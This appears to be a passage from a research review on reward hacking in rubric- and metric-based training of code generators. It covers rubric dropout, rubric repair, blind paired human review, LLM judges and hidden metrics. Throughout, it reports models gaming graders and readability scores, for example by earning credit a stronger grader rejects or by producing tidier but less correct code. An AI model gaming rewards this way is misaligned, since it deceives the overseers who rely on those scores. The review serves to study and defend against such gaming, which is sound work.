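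A team choosing between the models by the proxy score from GPT-4o-mini, the cheap grader, would have picked the worse one. At step 600 in science, GPT-4o-mini credited the fixed-rubric 8B model with 89.5% of the test criteria and the model trained with half the criteria dropped with 88.3%. Claude credited them with 46.0% and 53.4%. GPT-4o-mini accepted 43.4% of the criteria that Claude rejected for the first model and 34.7% for the second, as shares of all test criteria. (This is a simpler count than the exploitation rate used by Mahmoud and colleagues, which covers only newly credited criteria.)

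Most of the improvement was in criteria that asked for substantial content. With half of the criteria dropped, the 8B model's pass rate on science criteria that called for a comparison rose from 41.9% to 55.9%. On the medical criteria about communication, which are the closest to readability, it rose only from 35.4% to 35.9%.

Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most. The reference score in medicine was 27.0%, the lowest of any 8B run. They suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to game. However, the 1.2-point deficit is small given how much repeated runs can vary, and they tested a simplified version of the reweighting method.

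### Near-duplicate criteria and Block Dropout

Random dropout works poorly when several criteria reward the same thing. For example, the rubric for a medical question about the age at which children get an elbow injury has three criteria about the injury becoming rare after a certain age. If the program drops each criterion with a probability of 50%, it drops all three in only 12.5% of steps (0.5³). In the other steps, at least one still rewards the same sentence. Block Dropout puts such criteria in one group and keeps or drops the whole group, so it drops all three in 50% of steps.

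Yang and colleagues formed the groups using a model that turns each criterion's text into a list of numbers. They joined criteria whose numbers were similar enough and broke up any group that grew too large. The criteria in their science rubrics overlapped so much that dropping half of them one by one removed only about 20% of the variation in reward among answers to the same question.

Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six combinations of field and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest difference, for the 4B model in medicine, comes from the second of two runs of each method. Ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points in the first runs, so Block Dropout's average lead across both is less than a point.

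Code metrics have the same problem because many of them correlate with code length. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes earlier evidence that most metrics in a standard class-level set stopped predicting faults once researchers controlled for class size.

Suppose a readability score combines six measures: cyclomatic complexity, Halstead volume and line count, each per function, plus comment density, line width and consistent naming. Splitting functions into smaller pieces improves the first three. If the training program drops three measures at random at each step, it drops all of those three in only one step out of 20 on average, and splitting still raises the score in the rest. If it instead groups those three into one block and drops each block with a probability of 50%, splitting adds nothing to the score in half of the steps.

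Grouping by wording would probably miss this block, since "cyclomatic complexity" and "Halstead volume" have no words in common. It would be better to group metrics by how strongly they correlate, preferably on the generator's own code, because optimization can change those correlations. Yang and colleagues tried a version of this on saved answers, grouping criteria whose marks were strongly correlated. The average correlation between a dropped criterion and the remaining criterion most similar to it fell from 0.41 to 0.07. They tested the groups on the same marks they had used to build them, so 0.07 is a best case, and they did not train a model this way.

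Dropout also can't add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. Even without the length block, the example score rewards comment density, narrow lines and consistent names, and a generator can raise all three without helping a reader. Rotation spreads the optimization pressure over the available metrics, so it helps only if some of them are hard to satisfy without writing clearer code.

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) address uneven coverage without dropping any criteria. They found that some parts of a rubric score fell systematically while the total rose. Their method compares answers separately within each quality dimension, so a dimension with many criteria can't dominate. It also uses overall preferences to look for dimensions that the rubric lacks. They report more stable improvement in chat, science and medicine.

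### Writing new criteria as exploits appear

Rubrics can also gain criteria during training. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model to search for information and write long, cited reports. Each question starts with criteria based on a web search, and these stay in force throughout. At each step, the model writes eight reports, and GPT-4.1 uses them and the existing criteria to propose new ones. The new criteria reward strengths the rubric doesn't yet cover or penalize bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. After scoring, the program deletes any added criterion on which all eight reports scored the same and keeps the five others on which scores vary most.

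Training without the new criteria lowered the average benchmark score by up to two points, and the gap widened as training went on. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the new criteria including knowledge that the model found while searching. The new criteria may therefore help more by adding knowledge than by blocking exploits.

In a small side experiment that tests exploits more directly, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey of one research field. The only starting criterion was that the answer mention the field's first paper. Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code. When GPT-4.1 could add criteria, it added penalties for irrelevant code, and such answers became rarer than in a run with the fixed criterion. Because the experiment used one request and an almost empty rubric, it shows only that adding criteria during training can reduce an exploit.

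For code, this method could add a penalty for comments that repeat the code, which random dropout cannot do. But the model that writes the criteria has to recognize the problem, and a function split into vague pieces looks much like good practice. If all eight versions contain the same empty comments, a criterion against them doesn't distinguish between the versions, so the deletion rule removes it. Keeping the criteria that best separate the versions also resembles the reweighting that did badly in the dropout experiments, although here the criteria keep changing.

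Two other projects train the writer of the criteria along with the model. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), the writer earns rewards for criteria that separate good answers from bad ones and cover different qualities, and for staying close to a prepared rubric. *EvoLM* (2026) compared joint training with training the writer first and then freezing it. Joint training gave a slightly better model (69.3% against 68.3%), even though the frozen writer's criteria were more accurate on a fixed test. EvoLM's largest gains were on a programming benchmark that measures whether code works rather than whether it is readable.

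### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system that looks for exploits before training starts. A language model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion but fail the task. If the grader gives it full marks, a separate judge that doesn't see the criteria decides whether the answer has a serious flaw. Another model then rewrites the rubric. The system accepts the new version only if the flawed answer loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria remain. This continues for up to seven rounds, or until three consecutive rounds bring no change.

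The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed answers, the average was only 71.7%. The rubrics barely grew in length, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

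Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, and in every comparison that adjusted for length or style. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They did not track a reference score during training, so we can't tell from their results whether repair delays the score's peak or reduces the later decline. Repair can be combined with dropout, and its extra work is done only once, before training.

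A team could apply the same procedure to a readability rubric by asking a model for functions that pass every criterion and are still hard to follow. The second parcel function would be a good attack on a rubric that limits function length and requires comments. A language model judge may not notice what confuses a human reader, so it would be more reliable to have people attempt comprehension tasks on the flawed functions. The team would need these people only during the repair.

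### The nearest tests on code

Nobody seems to have tested rotating criteria on code readability. The closest training experiment on code, in *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), concerned web pages. When the grader judged source code and screenshots, models learned to write longer and longer styling and script code to raise their scores. A grader that also operated the page in a browser, clicking and filling in forms, led to higher test scores and stable code length. The Qwen Team changed the kind of evidence the grader used but did not rotate criteria. Operating a page tests whether it works, and the equivalent for readability would be a comprehension task.

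*From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) is closer in subject but does not rotate metrics. Its agents restructured existing code to improve one maintainability score, which also measured their success. They raised the score, but some of their changes introduced new dependencies between parts of the code, which the scoring tool flagged as poor design. They sometimes stopped short of a perfect score when they judged that a remaining problem was inherent in the algorithm. The paper claims improvement only on that score and acknowledges that part of the measured benefit comes from using one metric for both purposes.

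## Blind paired review of a model trained on a code-quality score

In a small experiment in June 2025, Robeyns and Laurence Aitchison trained models on a reward from static analysis. To look for reward hacking, they didn't rely only on the score they had optimized, but also had people compare the code in a blind paired review.

### What the score rewards

Robeyns and Aitchison built an analyzer for Python that combines existing tools, such as Pylint and Mypy, with checks of their own. It looks for problems with maintainability, security, performance and reliability, including high cyclomatic complexity, unused variables, missing documentation and weak hash functions. Each finding has a weight that depends on its severity: 0.5 for informational, 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. With W as the sum of these weights,

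quality score = 1 ÷ (1 + W)

total reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality score

The format term checks that the answer contains one well-formed block of code, and correctness is the share of unit tests the code passes. The table shows how a single finding affects code that passes every test and gets full marks for format.

| Findings | Quality score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
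| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One informational | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| One low | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| One medium | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| One high | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| One critical | 0.09 | 0.55 |

One low-severity finding halves the quality score. Code with no findings scores 0.70 even if it fails every test, which is more than working code with one medium-severity finding scores. It needs to pass only one test in six to match working code with one low-severity finding.

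The formula also gives most of the reward for the last fixes in a cleanup. Removing the last low-severity finding adds 0.5 to the quality score, but going from ten such findings to nine adds less than 0.01. Because W is a plain count, not adjusted for length, shorter code has fewer chances to lose points. Kadam cites an experiment in which static-analysis penalties alone pushed small models toward shorter answers. Robeyns and Aitchison's quality reward also led to shorter code on average, but short code is often clearer, so this alone isn't a sign of gaming.

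### What the reviewers preferred

The training set had 200 Python problems, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to bring out differences in code quality. Each came with poor starter code for the model to improve. In one problem, the starter code hashes every category name and writes to a log file, though the task requires neither. Robeyns and Aitchison trained each of three small models on these problems twice, once with the quality reward and once without it as a control. The table gives the results on problems outside the training set.

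| Model | Quality score: control | Quality score: with reward | Tests passed: control | Tests passed: with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 56.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 30.5% | 21.7% |

OLMo, the smallest model, ended up with tidier code that worked less often. The reward formula favors this outcome, since the gain in quality added about 0.037 to the reward and the loss in correctness subtracted only 0.026. With one run per setting, the drop in correctness could also be due to chance.

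The reviewers saw only Qwen's code. They preferred the version from the quality-trained model in 78.6% of 159 comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 71.6% to 84.3%. This is evidence that optimizing a fixed metric can help. The reviewers' choices weren't used in the reward, and the control had the same training except for the quality term, so extra practice on the problems can't explain the preference.

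Some of the published examples show improvements that most readers would welcome. In a function that adds up the cost of a shopping list, the control has an unused import and a variable that tracks whether each item was found but is never read. The quality-trained version drops both. Another pair, in which the task is to add up the list entries at certain positions, is more mixed. The control guards against positions beyond the end of the list, which can't occur. The quality-trained version removes this guard, so readers don't have to wonder about it. But it also adds type hints, which are tidy but add little information in such a short function, and a special case for an empty list, for which the rest of the code would return the same answer.

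Reviewers were asked to choose the snippet "of higher quality". The instruction didn't mention readability, and nobody tested whether reviewers understood the code they chose. Type hints, named constants and early checks are visible at a glance, so they could sway a reviewer who hasn't followed the logic. The analyzer or its component tools also tend to score these features well, so tidiness could account for part of the agreement between the reviewers and the score.

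Correctness may also have influenced the reviewers' choices, because the quality-trained model passed more tests. Robeyns and Aitchison warn that the paired examples may behave differently and may contain bugs. In one pair, the task is to count how many items in a list are out of order, and the control sorts the list before counting, so it always finds none. The quality-trained version counts correctly but computes a hash that it never uses. A reviewer could reasonably prefer this version because it works, regardless of how clear it is.

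A rough calculation suggests that correctness wasn't the main reason reviewers preferred the quality-trained model. Suppose that every solution either passes all its tests or fails them all, and that reviewers always choose a working solution over a broken one and otherwise guess. The 12-point difference in tests passed would then give that model about 56% of the choices, well short of the actual 78.6%.

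The confidence interval treats the 159 choices as independent. Robeyns and Aitchison don't say how many reviewers made them. If a few people made most of the choices, their personal tastes would add uncertainty that the interval leaves out.

The optimization was also light, with small models, 200 problems and a single comparison at the end. The Qwen result would fit the period before a peak like the one in the medical experiments, but we can't tell from it whether such a peak would come later. The score may be safer than some others in one respect, because it can't exceed 1. Once all the candidates for a problem are free of findings, they get the same quality score. A comment-density reward could keep increasing as the model adds comments.

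### Why people compare better than they rate

Robeyns and Aitchison could have asked for a score out of ten for each solution, but readers use such scales differently. If one reader gives two functions 4 and 3 and another gives them 3 and 2, they disagree about both scores but agree about which function is clearer. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) notes that the same person's scale can also shift when they repeat an experiment on another day.

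Developers' readability ratings can be inconsistent. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) looked for cases where one developer gave conflicting labels to snippets with very similar readability. It found 20–30% of assessments inconsistent, according to *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025). However, in *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), Java developers with similar backgrounds reached an agreement of 0.78 on readability, where 1 is perfect.

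The largest comparison of the two approaches for code is a study of prediction, *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026). De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro used the 50 Java methods from the experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues, plus 100 short snippets that 121 students had rated for readability. They trained eight kinds of model and prompted two language models on two tasks. The absolute task was to predict the result for one snippet, such as its average rating or whether readers answered the questions about it correctly. The relative task was to predict which of two snippets had the better result, or whether the results were equal.

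The tasks have different sets of possible answers, so De Silva and colleagues compared each model with the better of two naive strategies: always giving the most common answer, or guessing at random in proportion to how common each answer is. When predicting results averaged over readers, only 48% of the absolute classifiers beat the naive strategies, and the best average improvement was 33.4%. For the relative task, 96.8% did, and the best improvement was 159.8%. The relative task's advantage was less clear in predictions for individual developers, where it was ahead in 48 of 70 combinations of model and measure.

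De Silva and colleagues derived the order of each pair from separate measurements of the two snippets, without asking anyone to compare them. The results therefore show that the order is easier to predict from the code than the level, not that people judge it more reliably. The 2,500 pairs of Java methods also come from only 50 methods, so they contain much less information than 2,500 independent pairs would. Still, the results fit the idea that much of the noise in ratings is in where people place a snippet on the scale.

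*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) provides more direct evidence, though from computer-generated gestures rather than code. People rated gestures individually and also compared them in pairs. Comparison seemed more reliable and took 25 seconds per judgement, while rating took 31. The time saving may not carry over to code, since a reviewer has to read two functions to compare them.

### A protocol for paired review

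A sound paired review of a generator would extend Robeyns and Aitchison's design:

1. Draw tasks at random from the work the generator normally does. Problems with deliberately bad starter code will probably exaggerate the difference.
2. For each task, take one solution from the model trained on the metric and one from a control with the same training but without the metric.
3. Keep only pairs that return the same results on a broad set of inputs, and report how many pairs this removes. Otherwise reviewers may be choosing the code that works.
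4. Run the same formatter on both versions, put them side by side in random order, and repeat some pairs later with the sides swapped to see whether reviewers choose consistently.
5. Hide the origin of the code, all metric values and analyzer warnings, and any commit message that mentions a cleanup.
6. Ask which version makes it easier to work out what the code does, and allow the answer "no difference".
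7. Have several reviewers judge each pair, and allow for differences between reviewers and between tasks when calculating the margin of error.

Allowing ties is especially important for detecting gaming. If a metric rises without the code becoming easier to understand, careful reviewers should often see no difference. A forced choice hides this because reviewers then decide on whatever small difference they notice. Suppose that reviewers of 200 pairs find the new version clearer in 50, the old one clearer in 30 and no difference in 120. If the new version always has type hints and reviewers use them to break ties, a forced choice gives it 170 of 200, or 85%, although reviewers found it clearer in only a quarter of the pairs. The 78.6% for Qwen likewise measures how often reviewers preferred the code, but not by how much.

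Real ties may be common. De Silva and colleagues compared pairs of the Java methods by the share of readers who said they understood each one. The shares were equal in 13% of pairs and within 0.22 of each other, or roughly two readers in nine, in 65%.

Forcing a choice can also be useful. *How do annotations affect Java code readability?* (2024) left out a neutral answer because developers have to choose a design even when they have no clear preference. Its survey offered six answers, ranging from "definitely more readable" for one version to the same for the other. The two middle answers were for participants who found the versions similarly readable but preferred one. The analysis could then treat these answers as neutral, so the design records the preference and still shows how many pairs were close.

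To test whether reviewers prefer the trained model's code because it is tidier, a team could run a second set of pairs after using an automatic tool to clean up both versions. The tool would remove unused imports and variables, and either add type hints to both versions or strip them from both. If reviewers no longer prefer the trained model's code, the training mostly taught the model to do what such a tool can do afterwards. If they still prefer it, the code may still not be easier to understand, so a sample of the pairs also needs comprehension tasks.

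### What happens when reviewers see the metric

Metric values are worth hiding even from experienced reviewers, because a displayed number can change their judgement a lot. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) gave 43 software engineering students three Java methods, each with an invented understandability value next to it. One group saw 4 for every method and the other saw 8, on a scale from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). Both groups saw the same methods, all with a Cognitive Complexity of 19.

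For each method, the students worked out what five calls should return according to the documentation and what they actually returned. Bugs could make the two differ. The students then rated the method's difficulty on the same scale of 0 to 10. The summed ratings for the three methods averaged 15.40 out of 30 in the group that saw 4 and 20.83 in the group that saw 8, a large effect of 1.29 standard deviations. Showing a value four points higher raised the ratings by an average of 1.8 points per method.

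The groups scored the same for speed and correctness, 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect on performance, but the invented value clearly influenced opinions more than answers. A displayed metric may therefore affect comprehension tasks less than it affects reviewers' impressions.

Wyrich and colleagues had made the value convincing by first showing the students an easy example marked 1 and a hard one marked 9, and by telling anyone who asked that experts had developed the metric. Developers probably trust their team's real dashboard at least as much. Every group saw a number, so the experiment can't show whether seeing a 4 lowered ratings, seeing an 8 raised them, or both.

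The students rated one method at a time, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment with pairs. Showing both values in a paired review would probably do at least as much damage, because reviewers could see which version scored better. If they relied on those values, the proxy score would influence the reference score, and the check would then tend to confirm whatever the generator had optimized. Many code editors show complexity values or underline analyzer warnings by default, so reviewers need a plain viewer.

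### Language models as reviewers

A language model could replace the reviewers and judge thousands of pairs in the time a person needs for a few, but its scores may not match human judgments. For their CoReEval benchmark, Ouédraogo and colleagues tested ten models on 656 snippets that people had already rated, using many different prompts and settings. With general instructions, the models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. An older readability model based on hand-picked features reached 0.31 for Java.

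The models also rated more snippets as readable than people did (65% compared with 44%). Comments, naming, indentation and structure made up more than 82% of the features mentioned in the models' explanations, while clarity and complexity together made up less than 18%. A model that judges code this way would probably rate the second version of the parcel function as readable, because it has plenty of comments and a neat layout.

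Those ten models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now old, and six had seven billion parameters or fewer. *Back to the Future* tested GPT-6.1 Sol in October 2026 with the best simple prompt from CoReEval. The model's average correlation with human ratings was 0.537 over six sets, a clear improvement, but the correlations for individual sets ranged from 0.206 to 0.759. Posnett's model, a much simpler and older formula, averaged 0.528.

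GPT-6.1 Sol reached a correlation of 0.521 on the set that contains Java as well as CoReEval's Python and CUDA snippets. People rated the CUDA code much lower than the rest, so a model could get part of this correlation by giving CUDA low scores, even if it ranked the snippets within each language badly.

*Back to the Future* also tests GPT-6.1 Sol on real Java and Python classes deliberately damaged in 13 ways, such as scrambling names, removing comments and inserting unrelated code. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the damaged version a lower score in 95.5% of Java cases and 92.7% of Python cases. It did much worse on a three-statement snippet with an unexplained pair of true/false arguments and a very long last line. It mentioned both problems but still gave the snippet 18 out of 20, while 121 people gave it an average of 2.6 out of 5, among the lowest in its set. None of the 13 changes added comments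 that repeat the code or split a function into vague pieces, so the high detection rates provide little evidence about gaming.

Language models, like people, seem to judge better when they compare two responses than when they score each one separately. In *CriterAlign* (2026), model judges that scored each response on its own against a list of criteria predicted people's preferences between coding responses 47.5% to 50.3% of the time. A method that compared the two responses on each criterion reached 61.8%, and the full system, which also used guidance drawn from human preferences, reached 66.3%.

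Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested 13 judges on choices that developers had made during real work. Many judges changed their answer when the two options were swapped. When only answers that stayed the same after the swap were counted, the best judge agreed with the developer on 68% of code completions, 67% of chat answers and 56% of edits, where guessing would give 50%. Counting unstable answers as errors lowered accuracy by 8 to 24 points for the general-purpose models. The judges gave less weight to clarity than the developers did in completions and edits.

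People don't predict each other's choices perfectly either. In samples of 30 examples, the annotators' majority choice matched the original developer's on 83% of completions, 70% of chat answers and 67% of edits. Developers may also have chosen code for reasons other than clarity. The strongest judges in this test, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, so current models may do better. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that such judges' verdicts also depend on the model, the task format and the prompt.

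*ProjDevBench* (2026) gives a more favorable result. In that benchmark, coding agents build whole projects, and a language model's scores for qualities such as readability and organization correlated strongly with human experts' scores. Whole projects probably differ from each other more than two versions of the same function do, which would make them easier to rank.

De Silva and colleagues studied a case closer to gaming, in which code seems clear but misleads its readers. They chose pairs of methods where more readers said they understood one method, but more readers were also misled by it, meaning they said they understood it and then got at least one of three questions wrong. They counted the other method as easier to understand. By this standard, GPT-5.4 and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, gave the wrong answer in 66% to 77% of these pairs. The standard is harsh because a method that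 nobody claims to understand has no misled readers and so counts as easy. Some of the models' wrong answers may therefore be sensible. When readers had to get at least two questions wrong to count as misled, the error rate was still 56% to 70%.

For now, a language model is more useful for sorting pairs than for replacing the reviewers. It can flag versions with scrambled names or stray code, which leaves reviewers more time for pairs in which both versions look tidy. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the flagged pairs to measure how often the model is wrong.

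## Measures the generator was not given: readability commits by coding agents

Paired reviews take people's time, but a team can compute an undisclosed metric for every change with almost no effort. Disagreements between that metric and the visible one are hard to interpret. Recent studies of coding agents contain several such disagreements.

### Commits that agents described as readability improvements

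Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, collected 1,382,314 commits (saved sets of changes) by five coding agents. They searched the commit messages for eight terms, such as "readability", "clarity" and "easier to read". Only 4,115 commits (0.3%) had a message containing at least one of the terms. Of these, 577 changed at least one Python file, and 403 had files that the code-measuring tool radon could parse before and after the change.

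| Measure | Mean change | Median change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability Index (higher is better) | −3.25 | −0.12 | fell in 56.1% of commits |
| Cyclomatic complexity (lower is better) | +3.13 | 0 | rose in 42.7%, fell in 9.7% |
| Lines of code, with comments and blank lines | +27.6 | +6 | rose in 71.5% |

Horikawa and colleagues conclude that these commits often made the code worse by traditional measures, and that current agents lack a robust understanding of how to improve readability. The numbers support the first conclusion much better than the second.

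The median fall in the Maintainability Index was only about 0.12 on Radon's scale of 0 to 100. The index goes down as a file gets longer. The median commit added 2.6 lines of actual code, and adding that much to a 200-line file lowers the index by about 0.12 through length alone. Spreading one dense expression over three or four lines would have the same effect, though many readers would find the result easier to follow.

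Cyclomatic complexity has a similar problem if the researchers added it up over functions, because splitting a function then raises the total without adding a branch, as in the parcel example. They don't say whether they did. Two of the researchers read 231 of the commits and found that 42.4% dealt with complex, long or inadequate logic, more than any other problem. Yet complexity fell in only 9.7% of the measured commits. Even if all of those were commits about logic, fewer than a quarter of such commits lowered the metric. Adding up complexity over functions could explain this.

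Agents seem to work on logic more than people do. In an earlier study of human readability improvements, logic's share was 18.2%. The raw percentages exaggerate the gap because an agent's commit could get several labels, so the agents' shares add up to 126.5%, while the human shares add up to 100%. When the agents' shares are scaled to total 100%, logic makes up about 34% of their labels.

Some of the commits also did unrelated work. If an agent adds a feature, tidies the code around it and mentions readability in the commit message, the feature's lines and branches count against the cleanup. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The mean increase in length was more than four times the median, so a minority of large commits pulled the averages up.

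None of this is strictly readability gaming, because there was no proxy score. The agents only claimed that their changes made the code more readable, and as far as anyone knows, nobody had optimized the agents for a readability metric.

### Better style scores, worse maintainability scores

In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied two metrics to the same code. The benchmark has 100 tasks, each giving agents up to 20 rounds of changes to make an old version of a real Python project pass the tests of a newer version. The human developers took 233 days on average to get from one version to the other.

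Chen and colleagues compared each model's code with the human version on the tasks that the model solved, using the Maintainability Index and Pylint, which checks conventions such as line length and naming. Of the 20 models, 15 did better than the human developers on Pylint, but all 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index. Chen and colleagues conclude that models learn explicit, local conventions more easily than good overall structure.

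That is plausible, but the instructions may have contributed. The prompt told the agent writing the code to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope, whereas the human developers had months to reorganize whatever they liked. The agents did change fewer lines than the humans, and an agent that follows this prompt will not shorten a long file. The result points the same way for 20 models, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but all 20 were given the same prompt and compared with the same human code, so any bias from either would affect them all. Most models solved fewer than half of the tasks, and the comparison covers only the tasks they solved.

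### What a divergence can mean

When a visible measure improves and a hidden one gets worse, gaming is one possible reason. Other possible reasons are that the hidden measure is a poor one or that the change traded one quality for another.

In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026) used a tool called PyQu to score 747 commits in which agents restructured code. PyQu's machine-learned classifiers label whether a commit improved each of five qualities. They labelled 24.0% of commits as more understandable and 14.9% as more maintainable. Conformance to style rules was the metric that best separated the commits labelled more understandable from the rest, and for maintainability it was a reduction in lines. A change that makes code tidier but longer could therefore earn the first label but not the second, whether or not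 it helps a reader. Two of the researchers also read 100 commits that PyQu had not counted as improvements. Many were simple renamings, which can help a reader but may hardly affect these metrics.

Metrics also miss improvements made by human developers. *On the Importance and Shortcomings of Code Readability Metrics* (2021) describes research on commits in which developers said they were improving a specific quality, such as complexity or readability. Neither cyclomatic complexity nor two learned readability models could adequately detect the improvements. The paper also describes a study in which readability scores sometimes fell after a commit meant to improve readability.

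In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, an agent restructured 24,620 short programs twice, once with access to a maintainability score called CodeHealth and once without. With the score, it removed 96% of the overlong methods in Java. But cases of too many arguments rose from 1,080 to 4,825, because the pieces of a divided method have to pass data to each other. A reader gets shorter methods but has more values to track between them. Whether this helps depends on the code and can't be determined by counting either problem.

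Test results from the same experiment are easier to interpret, because the agent never saw the tests and a broken program is a loss however readable it is. When the agent had access to the score, the share of Java programs that passed fell from 77.2% to 68.6%. In C++ the share fell by only 2.3 points, and the code may not be the cause. The server that supplied the score crashed in almost 6% of the C++ runs, and the researchers counted these as failures.

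### The baseline

To choose between these explanations, a team needs to know how the two scores moved together before optimization. It can sample many solutions from the original generator, compute both scores for each, and estimate how much the hidden score changes when the visible one rises. The team can then use this estimate to predict the optimized generator's hidden score from its visible one.

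If, for example, training raised the visible score by 30 points and the hidden score fell by 3, the interpretation of that fall would depend entirely on how the two scores were related before training.

| Change in hidden score per 10 visible points, before training | Predicted change | Actual change | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +6 | −3 | Training broke the link, through gaming or a trade |
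| 0 | 0 | −3 | The visible score never predicted the hidden one, so the fall needs another explanation |
| −1 | −3 | −3 | The measures always conflicted, and training changed nothing |

For best-of-n sampling, the prediction should hold on average if the original model sometimes scores that high, because ranking samples only by visible score doesn't change the average hidden score at a given visible score. Training can change that average. If a trained model's hidden scores are well below the prediction, the model has found a different way to reach high visible scores. The baseline can't show whether this is gaming or a reasonable trade-off, so someone has to read the changes and test whether people understand the new code better.

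A control group serves a similar purpose. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, the agent without access to the score also raised the number of cases of too many arguments in Java, to about 2,800. Only the remaining 2,000 or so can be due to the score and the instructions that came with it.

Horikawa and colleagues had no such comparison for their metrics. They could have run radon on the agents' other Python commits, or on human commits with the same keywords. Software tends to grow, so most commits probably add lines whatever their purpose. If 80% of the agents' other commits made the code longer, the 71.5% for readability commits would be lower than usual.

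Trautsch, Erbel and colleagues (2021) provide the closest human baseline in *What really changes when developers intend to improve their source code*. They sorted 125,482 commits from 54 Java projects by the intent stated in the message, using a model trained on 2,533 commits they had labeled by hand. Compared with other changes, commits meant to improve internal quality moved most metrics in the desired direction, while bug fixes tended to add complexity. The agents' readability commits look worse than this human work, although the study covered every kind of internal improvement, not just readability, and only Java projects.

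Agents also did better in Java. In *Agentic Refactoring*, an overlapping team (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3,907 commits in which agents explicitly set out to restructure Java code, and found small but statistically significant reductions in class size and complexity. The programming language, the search terms and the measuring tool could therefore matter as much as whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

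Human judgements need a baseline as well. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of software projects decided whether they would accept patches written by AI. They also judged 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore reports each model's approval rate as a share of that 68%, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%. Without this correction, the reviewers' inconsistency would lower the models' scores.

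### Four strategies against gaming

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes ways to protect a metric from the people evaluated by it, such as employees and students. Four of these methods also apply to code generators, and each has a drawback.

Secrecy is the simplest approach, because nobody can aim for a metric they don't know. It works only as long as nobody guesses the metric, and cyclomatic complexity and the Maintainability Index are the first two anyone would guess. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, an earlier version of the same work, adds that people can infer a metric from the rewards they receive or from visible data collection, and that insiders may reveal it. Secrecy also slows learning, because a developer who hears only that a release failed doesn't know what to fix.

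Randomization means choosing at random which metrics count or how much weight each one gets. This reduces the average benefit of gaming any single metric, and dropping random criteria during training relies on the same idea. However, random weights don't reflect what matters most. A team that draws one metric for each release may draw a weak one, and it can't directly compare releases judged by different metrics.

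Diversification means using several metrics at once. Manheim points out that the designer must then work out how someone could game each one, and that extra metrics don't help if one trick defeats them all. For example, testing students in more subjects won't stop those who cheat on tests. A set of code metrics that all vary with length has the same weakness.

The last strategy is to choose the criteria only after the work is done. Evaluators can then read the code, notice that half the comments repeat the line below them, and count such comments. But they can also choose criteria that confirm what they already believed, and the feedback comes late. An evaluator who tries 20 unrelated metrics should also expect about one to show a "significant" change by chance, so any criterion found this way needs a second test on fresh code. Manheim suggests limiting the choice to dropping or reweighting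 items on a list announced in advance, or leaving it to someone with no stake in the result. Evaluators could also specify a random procedure beforehand, which removes the suspicion that they picked the criteria to suit themselves.

### The objection to hidden measures, and a reply

Hidden measures can be unfair to a generator's developers. If a company rejects their tool because of a secret score, they can't check whether the score makes sense. This is a serious worry because the available metrics are so unreliable. A rule against any fall in the Maintainability Index would have rejected more than half of the readability commits, probably including many good ones. Hidden measures also tend to leak, and a team that doesn't notice will keep trusting a measure that no longer works.

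Computer security has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) explains why experts distrust systems that are safe only while nobody knows how they work. Kerckhoffs' principle, from 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but they warn that relying on secrecy creates a false sense of security and prevents outsiders from finding flaws.

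A measure has to be secret only until the team has used it. After scoring the code, the team can publish the measure's definition, the sampled code and the results. The generator's developers can then repeat the calculation and challenge it. The measure is then public, so the next check needs a new one. Security researchers do something similar when they report a flaw privately and publish it after the maker has had time to fix it. Manheim also recommends using a secret metric once and then changing it, as schools do with exam questions, but warns that knowing the usual types of question still gives an advantage.

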